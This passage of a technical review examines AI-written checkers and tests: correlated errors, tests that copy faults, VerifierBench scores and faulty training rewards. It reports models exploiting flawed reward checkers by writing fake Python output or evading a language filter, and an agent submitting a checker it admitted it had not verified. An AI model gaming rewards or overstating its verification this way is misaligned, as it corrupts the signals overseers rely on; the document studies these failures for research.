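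Accepting a solution if any one of four programs passes it helps when the model writes code poorly, because its programs often fail correct solutions. If each program passes 60% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, independently of the others, the rule accepts 97% of correct solutions and 34% of wrong ones, and J rises from 0.50 to 0.63. If each program instead passes 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the rule accepts 76% of wrong solutions, and J falls from 0.60 to 0.24. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks of one candidate tend to agree, so real programs aren't independent and both effects would be smaller.

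One of the main results in *T1* is that the 1B model outperforms Llama-3.1-8B, but the 1B model had 64 attempts at each problem while the 8B model had one, so the comparison with voting is fairer. The small model works alone once trained, but it depended on a stronger code writer for its training examples.

Small models can also learn to judge programs without running them. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. Guessing would score 32.1%. The full training method is reinforcement learning in which the model reasons at length and learns from both its successes and its failures, using fresh attempts throughout training. They then changed one part of this method at a time.

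| Training recipe | 1.5B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% | 54.3% |
| Successes only | 32.3% | about 68% |
| Examples prepared in advance, no fresh attempts | 21.1% | 73.9% |

The best shortcut depends on the size of the model. Preparing the examples in advance lowers the 14B model's score by less than 7 points and cuts the cost of each training step from $36.99 to $7.09. With the same shortcut, the 1.5B model performs very poorly and gives a readable verdict in only 43% of cases. About half of those readable verdicts are right, so the problem is again largely with the model's output rather than its judgement.

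In a more realistic test, each trained model chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. A random choice was correct 15.6% of the time, and running the benchmark's real tests raised this to 26.2%. The trained models were correct between 16.6% and 24.8% of the time, so the best got most of the possible gain without running any code, and the worst got almost none.

### Whether strong models have passed the limit

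One view is that the limit no longer applies. On school-level word problems, text-davinci-002 had passed it by 2022 and Phi-3-mini, a model small enough to run on a phone, by 2024. Galanti and colleagues found that a 7B coding model benefited from its own tests on all four of their benchmarks. The strongest models of 2026 write far better code than any of these.

The other view is that a model must be more capable to check harder problems. Toh and colleagues had to replace Phi-3-mini with GPT-4o when they moved from GSM8K to MATH. In *T1*, the programs helped the 1B model on MATH problems of medium difficulty, but its accuracy dipped at the hardest level and fell in geometry.

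*Aletheia* shows that a model can be capable enough for easy comparisons but not for hard ones. It tested the same trained models on both. In the easy lists, the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests, while in the hard lists they passed 70% to 90%. The best 14B model scored 88.0% on the easy lists and 66.8% on the hard ones. The 1.5B model with short reasoning did better than guessing on the easy lists, with 38.8%, but not on the hard ones, with 31.2%.

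Larger models also lose accuracy on hard material. *Checking the Checkers* reports that general language models used as judges lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. Yin and colleagues found that checkers generated by GPT-6 Astra still rejected 545 of 1,566 valid cases on agent tasks.

The second view fits this evidence better, because J describes a model on a particular kind of task, not a model in general. Strong models have passed the limit for word problems and short functions. On agents' tasks, Astra's checkers have a false rejection rate of about a third, which shows that a very capable model can still be far from reliable. That rate doesn't put Astra below the limit for these tasks, because its checkers are informative as long as they accept invalid work less often than valid work.

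Even an informative checker can do harm when the solver is strong, as the DeepSeek results with thinking turned on suggested. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker that is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers will reject 95 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so about two out of three rejections are mistakes.

### Choosing who writes the check

If a stronger model is available, the first thing to try is having it solve the problem. Using it only to write checks makes sense when the pipeline has to keep the solver's work, for example to measure or train that solver, or when one program can check many answers. A set of tests for a function can check a hundred candidates, whereas PROVE needs a new program for every solution.

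It is reasonable for a model to check its own answers with code when it writes programs about as well as it reasons in words on the same kind of problem. Phi-3-mini met this condition on GSM8K, scoring 84% with programs and 86% in words. Llama-3.2-3B did not, scoring 33% with programs and 82% in words, though its results with voting suggest that fixing its output format might be enough to close the gap. For a model that barely meets the condition, checks that substitute the answer into the question are safer than checks that solve the problem again.

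A specially trained small checker suits a pipeline that has to run on limited hardware or check many similar answers. The programs in *T1* took about 611 tokens per solution, compared with 4,431 for the judge that reasoned in words, and the filter stayed competitive when trained on a tenth of its data. However, training the checker requires a stronger model or reliable labels, and the results at the hardest level of MATH suggest it is a poor choice for problems much harder than those it handles well.

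It is better to leave out the code check if none of these checkers accepts correct answers clearly more often than wrong ones on a labelled sample of the real task. Qwen2-1.5B could hardly write a usable program, but a plain vote among 16 solutions written in words raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 57.71% to 71.57%.

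## When the checker repeats the error it should catch

A checker that makes the same mistakes as a solver can accept most of that solver's wrong answers, even if it rejects nine out of ten wrong answers from other sources. In the Hamdi study, the program and its test shared an error in 28.5% of the wrong submissions.

### Two ways to share an error

The solver and the checker may both misread the task. Suppose the task is to find the radius of the smallest circle that contains three points, and a model instead computes the radius of the circle that passes through all three. These circles differ for some triangles. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. A checker based on the same misreading will also compute 13 and accept the answer. This can happen even if the model that wrote the checker never saw the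 solution.

A model that sees a faulty program while writing a test may also copy the program's error, by taking the expected result from what the program does instead of what the task requires. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) reversed a condition in one function from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. A model that saw the faulty code wrote a test requiring an ordinary call with default settings to raise an error. The test passes on the faulty function and fails on the correct one.

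Hiding the program from the model that writes the test prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent a shared misreading.

### What a shared error costs

In the earlier example with 100 answers, the checker accepted 63 of the 70 correct answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. If half of the 30 wrong answers come from an error that the checker repeats, it accepts all 15 of those and 10% of the other 15, for an average of 16.5 wrong answers accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct then falls from 95.5% to 63/79.5, or 79.2%.

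In general, if a share s of the wrong answers rests on a shared error, then

share of wrong answers accepted = s + (1 − s)·(1 − TNR)

where TNR is the checker's true negative rate on the other wrong answers. When s is one half, the checker rejects only 45% of this solver's wrong answers. If every wrong answer rested on a shared error, the checker would accept all 30 of them and 63 of the 70 correct ones. Only 67.7% of the accepted answers would then be correct, compared with 70% before any checking.

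Adding checks doesn't help if they all come from the same misreading. In the table below, an answer must pass every check. Each check is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, except that all of them accept the shared error.

| Number of checks | Correct among accepted, no shared errors | Correct among accepted, half the wrong answers share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 79.2% |
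| 2 | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.3% |

A second check removes nearly all the remaining wrong answers when the solver and checker don't share errors. If they do, extra checks make the result slightly worse, because they reject more correct answers while the same 15 wrong ones pass every time. In the circle example, a solver and a checker with the same misreading would agree on every triangle, no matter how many were tested.

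Errors also coincide because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula that builds on a 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. Let b be the chance that the solver makes an error on a particular task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Over all tasks,

chance of an undetected error = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

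The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and b and t are both 10% on the easy tasks and 50% on the hard ones. Both averages are 30%, so multiplying them gives an estimate that 9% of tasks have an undetected error. The true rate is 1% on the easy tasks and 25% on the hard ones, which averages to 13%.

Ghanem suggests measuring how far a checker shares a solver's errors by dividing the checker's miss rate on the solver's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. In the example with 100 answers, the ratio is 55% divided by 10%, or 5.5. Ghanem did not test this measure on real models.

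### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Some engineers also argued that two versions could be tested by running both on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. Both ideas depend on the versions failing on different inputs.

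Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

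Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 127 tests would have had more than one failure.

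The programs contained 45 faults, and about half appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the comparison has limited precision. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one student considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. The shared faults also occurred at both universities, so they didn't come from one group of classmates.

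The count of joint failures somewhat overstates how many errors a comparison would miss. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test but give different outputs. Knight and Leveson also stress that their result doesn't make multiple versions useless, only less reliable than if they failed independently.

### Tests written after faulty code

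A model that writes a program and then its tests can repeat the same misreading in both, as the students could in their separate programs. It can also copy from the program when it writes the tests, whereas the students couldn't copy from each other's programs.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of seeing a faulty program first. They used five models, most of them small: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the mini versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The models wrote ten programs for each task. From those that ran but gave wrong outputs, the researchers removed any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then chose the one that failed the fewest for each task.

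A set of tests caught a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. The models' tests caught about 25% of the faults when written in a new conversation from the task description alone, but only about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier reply. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

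The gap remained when the models were asked to work more carefully by summarising the code first, reasoning step by step, or questioning and correcting their own tests. With each method, the share of faults they caught was 13 to 16 points lower on average than when they worked from the description alone.

Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults. Most sets of tests ran more than 95% of the program's lines, whether or not the model had seen the code.

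The difference seems to come from the expected outputs. The researchers also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to use such an input, yet they caught the most faults. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected outputs directly, but they think it likely that models that saw the code often chose inputs that could have exposed the fault and then wrote the wrong expected output.

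Once a model had the code, it made little use of the task description. Tests based on both caught only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone. On the MBPP tasks, even tests based on deliberately vague descriptions were 10.6 to 14.0 points better than tests based on the code and a full description.

The 25% and 14% detection rates are for faults that were hard to find, and the same models would probably catch a larger share of an ordinary mix of faults. But even without seeing the code, they missed three-quarters of these faults. Some of their tests never reached the fault. Others may have been based on the same misreading as the program, but the study doesn't show how many were.

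### Tests that protect a fault

Models also make this mistake when they judge tests instead of writing them. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models Java code and an assertion (a line of a test that states the expected result), and asked whether the assertion was correct. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.3% of correct assertions when it saw the correct code but only 46.6% when it saw faulty code, although the intended behaviour was the same. The other three models' acceptance rates were 7 to 16 percentage points lower with the faulty code.

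These are older models, and most did poorly on the task even when the code was correct. Descriptive names helped them work out what the code was meant to do. Replacing the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var0` lowered accuracy by up to 15.4 points.

A test that copies a fault can cause trouble long after the model writes it. Charoosaei and colleagues studied such tests in 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from SciPy, the quantum computing library Qiskit and the data analysis library pandas. They planted small faults, such as a changed constant or comparison, and kept those that the project's own tests missed but that some test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code. A test requires the fault if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the correct one, and it reveals the fault if it does the opposite.

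| Project | Tests that require the fault | Tests that reveal the fault | Tests requiring the fault that still did so at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 85.5% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 82.8% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 90.9% |

The other tests gave the same result on both versions. When a test stopped requiring the fault, it was nearly always because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests later caught 36.3% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. If a developer repairs the fault, the model's test fails, which makes the repair look like a new bug.

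Much of this comes from the procedure, which follows common practice. The model revised each test until it passed on the current code, and ordinary tools discard tests that still fail. A test reveals a fault by failing on the faulty code, so these tools discard the tests that would have found it. The researchers kept such tests to count them. Their percentages come from planted faults and one small model, and might differ for natural faults or stronger models.

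### Hiding the code and starting a new session

The simplest precaution is to write the tests before the program, when there is no code to copy. If the program already exists, a pipeline can start a new session and give the tester only the task description.

A new session doesn't help if it still includes the code, because seeing the code makes the model miss more faults, whether or not it remembers writing it. In one condition, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) gave the model the description and the faulty program in a fresh conversation. It caught between 9.1 and 18.2 points fewer faults than with the description alone, about as bad as continuing the original conversation.

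The same reasoning applies to a tester that can run a program but not read it, as in the Hamdi experiment with separate coders and testers. Running the program is a good way to check whether it meets an expectation, but if the tester takes the expectation from the program's output, the test will copy any error in that output.

These precautions still leave the same model reading the same description. If it misread the task the first time, it may misread it again.

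### Using a different model

Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, even though a different model might read the task differently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Of those 48, 27 also passed a million further tests without failing. But two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the roughly 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

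In the most common mistake, the one from the circle example, programs in all three languages and from several agent systems computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The researchers compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which alone added 218 to the single-program average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

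Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested this on a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models attempted 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of the expected gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

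Models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same wrong answer to a benchmark question, especially when both are accurate overall. Some of the closest matches were between models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The fact that a checker comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that it will make different mistakes.

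The accuracy of the second model can matter more than its origin. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same statements. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false statements both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8% of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Replacing one model with another that accepts 10% of false statements, while the correlation stays at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%.

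The correlations in this example come from the study's results for 15 open models. The models judged fixed statements rather than code, and the researchers used simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

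Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. A pipeline could similarly test a checker by giving it two answers that can't both be right and checking whether it accepts both. This test doesn't expose a checker that consistently accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, as the checker in the circle example would.

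A different model is most useful as a checker when it has knowledge that the first one lacks. In a small experiment by Zietsman (2026), a function swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude marked the swapped values as correct in all five of its reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake in all five.

### A separate tester in practice

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared two choices of tester: a fresh session of the same model and a different model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. One service handled documents and payments, one handled room bookings, and one handled equipment loans. Separate testers then wrote their own tests. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services containing 46 planted faults and repeated the process five times.

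| Tester and what it received | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet, the session that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Sonnet, new session, specification only | 90.6% |
| Sonnet, new session, specification and program | 93.7% |
| Sonnet, new session, specification first, then program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then program | 85.1% |

The best separate tester did better than the original session on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on 34. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request, and the key has to belong to the user, not to one login session. The original model programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests passed a version that got this wrong.

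Every program that Sonnet wrote in this study was correct, so its tests had no misreading to repeat. The study instead shows that a model's own tests can be incomplete. The testers who saw the program were also seeing correct code, which may be why it didn't hurt their performance, whereas faulty code did hurt the models' performance in the Konstantinou experiment.

Sion and April conclude that a fresh session strengthened the evidence more than a different model did, but their results support this only weakly. The separate testers used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens per run, and those that saw the program also received examples of small changes their tests had missed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra work. The study also compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester on these tasks.

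Separate tests also caused false rejections. If a pipeline had required every test to pass, the best tester would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a bug in the researchers' harness, which ran some tests without their inputs. After fixing the bug, they still counted 8 blocked runs, although less than 1% of the tests contained a real misreading of the specification. Under that requirement, one bad test in a large set is enough to reject a correct program.

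The paper also proposes a broader process that the study didn't test. Before any coding, a person would approve a "verification contract" that lists what the tests must demonstrate. Afterwards, a report would set out the evidence for each requirement and what remains unverified, and a person would decide whether to release the software. The study's testers worked directly from the specification, with no contract or report. Because Sonnet wrote no faulty programs, the study couldn't measure how often the process would have stopped one.

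Testers that started from the specification flagged at least one question about its meaning in 91.1% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left some points open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The best tester flagged this question in all five runs, while the session that wrote the program never did. If a person answers such questions before anyone writes code, the program and its tests don't have to rely on the same guess.

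A tester can only ask about a gap it notices. In another part of Zietsman's experiment, a function broke a medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. Four reviewing tools, using models from three companies, examined the function five times each, and none caught the mistake. Tests based on the written rule did catch it, but Zietsman had planted the mistake and written the tests to find it. When a task depends on a rule that models may not know, the task description has to state the rule.

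## Checkers for agents' tasks and for training rewards

An agent exchanging an item for a customer might look up the order first or the customer first, and it might run extra queries. A checker has to accept all of these routes, so a model that is good at the task can still write a bad checker, for example by treating a choice it happened to make as a requirement.

### How VerifierBench measures checkers

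Yin and colleagues built their 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of them, the agent has to call the right functions with the right arguments. In 80, it has to get the right result in an environment such as a shop's order system, and in 47 it has to repair a code repository. For each task, the model gets the same instructions and environment as a solver and writes one checker, which it can try on solutions it makes up. Yin and colleagues then run the checker on hidden cases, whose labels they audited beforehand.

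| Hidden cases | Right verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | accept | 222 |
| The same solution in another form | accept | 840 |
| A different implementation or route | accept | 504 |
| Ordinary mistakes, such as a missing step | reject | 2,629 |
| Attempts to exploit gaps in the checking | reject | 798 |

Of these 4,993 cases, 1,566 are valid and 3,427 are invalid. Yin and colleagues average the checkers' true positive rates (TPR) and true negative rates (TNR) over all tasks, and the model's score is

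score = TPR + TNR − 100

The score is Youden's index, J, multiplied by 100, so a checker that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. Crashes and other missing verdicts count as errors whether the work is valid or invalid, so a checker that often crashes can score below 0 even if it never accepts invalid work.

Nineteen models wrote checkers in the same harness, called Pi. The table shows eight of them.

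| Model | Score | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.7 | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 22.8 | 27.4% | 95.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 21.1% | 89.5% |

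Of the 19 models, Astra scored highest and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini lowest. Every model accepted valid work less reliably than it rejected invalid work. The averages across models show that the size of this gap depended heavily on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Changes to an environment | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
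| Code repairs | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On tasks that change an environment, every model's checkers accepted less than half of the valid work. Astra's accepted 31.0%, compared with 92.8% on function calls. A model's overall score therefore poorly predicts how well its checkers will do on a particular kind of task.

### Checkers that reject everything

Most of the false rejections came from checkers that returned FAIL on every case for their task, valid or not. For the nine models for which Yin and colleagues had task-by-task records, these checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

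In a separate run, Astra wrote another full set of 222 checkers, of which 75 rejected everything. The set as a whole accepted 64.0% of valid work and rejected 95.0% of invalid work. Since the 75 all-reject checkers accepted 0% and rejected 100%, we can work out the averages for the other 147:

valid work accepted = 64.0 × 222 / 147 ≈ 97%

invalid work rejected = (95.0 × 222 − 100 × 75) / 147 ≈ 92%

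About a third of Astra's checkers were useless and the rest were very good on average, so the 64% figure doesn't describe a typical checker. Anyone who could run each checker on one valid solution from the hidden cases would have found all 75 useless ones.

A high rejection rate can mislead because a checker that rejects everything also rejects all invalid work and every attempt to exploit it. Checkers of this kind raised Astra's average rejection rate from about 92% to 95%, which makes the set look stricter and safer than its working checkers are. On tasks that change an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted none of the attempts to exploit gaps, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid work. On code repairs, checkers from 17 of the 19 models accepted no such attempts, and those models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

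### The query missing from the list

One of Astra's all-reject checkers was for a banking task. The agent had to submit a credit card application that the customer wanted and record the reason for closing an account. It was also allowed to look up the customer's past disputes, which changes nothing. To prevent unrelated changes, the checker rejected any solution that used a tool outside a list of allowed tools, but the list left out the dispute query. The code below is a simplified illustration with invented names.

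```python
ALLOWED = {"get_customer", "submit_application", "record_reason"}

def verdict(calls, final_state):
    if any(call.name not in ALLOWED for call in calls):
        return "FAIL"
    return "PASS" if task_done(final_state) else "FAIL"
```

All nine valid solutions in the hidden cases included the dispute query, so the checker rejected them at the first condition without examining what the agent had achieved. The checker would have served Astra's purpose without this fault if it had rejected only unlisted tools that change something.

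Astra tested the checker on a solution it had written as an example of correct work. That solution also left out the dispute query, so the test couldn't have exposed the missing entry. The test didn't pass either, because the checker needed a run in the environment to replay the solution and Astra had used up its allowance of runs. Astra acknowledged that it hadn't finished confirming that correct work would pass, but submitted the checker anyway.

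### Why self-tests missed such faults

Yin and colleagues read the code and records of 16 faulty checkers that Astra had written for 12 tasks. Each checker enforced a condition that its task didn't impose. In eight cases, including the bank example, no self-test had shown the complete checker accepting a correct solution. These eight checkers later rejected all 72 valid cases they received. One of them used keywords to identify three office items in an order. Its list included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two items and rejected the order.

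In the other eight, the self-tests passed but used only solutions that the unnecessary condition allowed. For a repair to Django, the web framework, Astra's checker rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. Some of Django's files with that name contain ordinary source code, and all four valid cases changed one of them. Astra's self-test changed a different file, `query.py`. Astra fixed several technical problems until the checker accepted its correct repair and rejected its incorrect one, but it never checked whether the rule about file names was necessary.

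More self-tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Another correct repair to `query.py` would also have passed. An incorrect repair to an `__init__.py` file would have failed, which would have looked like a success even if the checker had rejected it only because of the file name. The checker needed to be tested on a correct repair in a file that it refused to accept. Astra wrote another checker for the same task that protected the test files, allowed changes to ordinary source files and ran the code. It accepted all four valid repairs and rejected all ten invalid ones, so dropping the rule about file names let no invalid repairs through in this case.

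Yin and colleagues chose the 16 checkers in order to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

### What the harness and extra effort changed

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in Pi and 66.2 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The score of 66.2 was the best of all 36 combinations of model and harness. In Claude Code, the model accepted more of the valid work (75.8% instead of 67.7%) and rejected more of the invalid work (90.4% instead of 86.3%). Gemini 3.5 Flash also improved in Google's harness, from 35.7 to 50.7. But every OpenAI model that ran in OpenAI's Codex scored lower there, with Astra falling from 62.1 to 58.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.9 to 26.2.

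These differences aren't due to the harness software alone. In the surviving records, Opus used high-effort thinking in Claude Code, while thinking was off in the Pi records that list a setting.

One task shows how the harness can affect a checker. A customer wanted to exchange earbuds for a pair with a different water resistance. In Claude Code, Opus carried out the exchange in the environment and saved the result for its checker to compare against. This checker accepted all nine valid cases and rejected all eight invalid ones. In Pi, Opus's commands failed, and its checker, which relied on replaying an exchange that Opus had never completed, rejected all 17 cases. When a checker needs an expected result, carrying out the task once is a good way to get one, though the checker must still allow for other acceptable results.

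Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to high made little difference to its total score, which rose by 0.5 points in Pi and fell by 1.3 points in Claude Code. Scores rose slightly on code repairs and fell on tasks that change an environment.

One possible reason is that Astra used up its runs too early. Each task allowed 20 runs in the environment, shared between exploring it and testing the checker. In Pi, on the 127 tasks that used such runs, Astra tried to exceed the limit on 4 at low effort and 77 at high effort. At high effort, it did so on 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks before writing any of the checker. Yin and colleagues suggest that a pipeline could reserve some runs for testing the finished checker, but they didn't test the idea.

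### What a wrong verdict teaches

When a checker supplies the rewards in GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt gets a reward r, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then uses the advantage of each attempt:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average and standard deviation are taken over the attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages of four attempts under four different checkers.

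| Attempt | Sound checker | Accepts wrong attempt C | Rejects valid attempt B | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid, usual method | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
| B: valid, unusual method | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C: wrong in a subtle way | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| D: plainly wrong | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

When a checker accepts an invalid attempt, training rewards that attempt as much as the valid ones. Rejecting a valid attempt discourages a valid method as strongly as a mistake. A checker that rejects everything gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task and the computation is wasted. This can still do less harm than a checker that accepts one valid method and rejects the others.

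Rad and colleagues put random errors into their rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used long sums of decimal numbers, for which a perfect checker exists. They put one fault at a time into the checker and used it to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

False rejections mostly delayed training. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then improved as usual. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English caused only a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language-identification program misclassified.

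False acceptances did lasting damage. A checker that accepted answers close to the right one soon accepted nearly everything, and accuracy plateaued below the level reached with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting any answer containing the word "Certainly" was much less harmful, because the models just added that word to the start of their usual working.

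Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed the answers consistently too high or too low. J is therefore a limited measure of a checker meant for training, since two checkers with the same J can lead to very different results.

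Using the perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly prevented the early halt in progress, but preventing the collapse required using it for every second step.

False rejections can also lower a model's final accuracy if the model has no easy way around them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write answer keys, meant to list all the acceptable answers to a question, and used the keys as rewards. On a task with exactly known answers, training on the model's key gave an accuracy 1.9 points lower than training on the complete key, even though the model's key contained about 93% of the right answers. Accuracy was lower in all six pairs of runs. Such omissions are also hard to spot. When models reviewed a key, they noticed planted wrong answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The models wrote their keys in one go without extended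 reasoning. When the researchers allowed extended reasoning on a task with a simple rule, it removed much of the difficulty.

### An experiment with leaky tests

Egashira used artificial faults, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of faults already present in a widely used set of tests. Zhang preregistered the main question and the method of analysis, fixing them before the main experiment began.

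Zhang compared two groups of training runs that differed only in the reward. Both used the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP and the same amount of training, 400 steps in each of five runs. In one group, the model earned the reward by passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, which are leaky, meaning they let some wrong programs through. In the other, it had to pass a different, automatically generated set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang then measured both groups on 292 new tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

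The models trained on the leaky tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other group, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. The upper limit of the estimated loss was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The gap was this small even though the final measurement used the same kind of tests that the other group had trained on. The leak therefore made the models look better during training than they were, but did little measurable harm to their ability.

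Some of the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward on the original tests but failed the larger test set. Of these, 47.6% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of errors in the larger set, such as a wrong expected output or an input the task didn't allow, so a stricter set of tests can also reject correct programs.

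In 11.9% of the groups of attempts in which at least one program passed the leaky tests, every program that passed them failed the larger set, so only suspect programs had a positive advantage. Yet the share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances didn't grow during training. The untrained model already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, so training with the leaky tests seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common.

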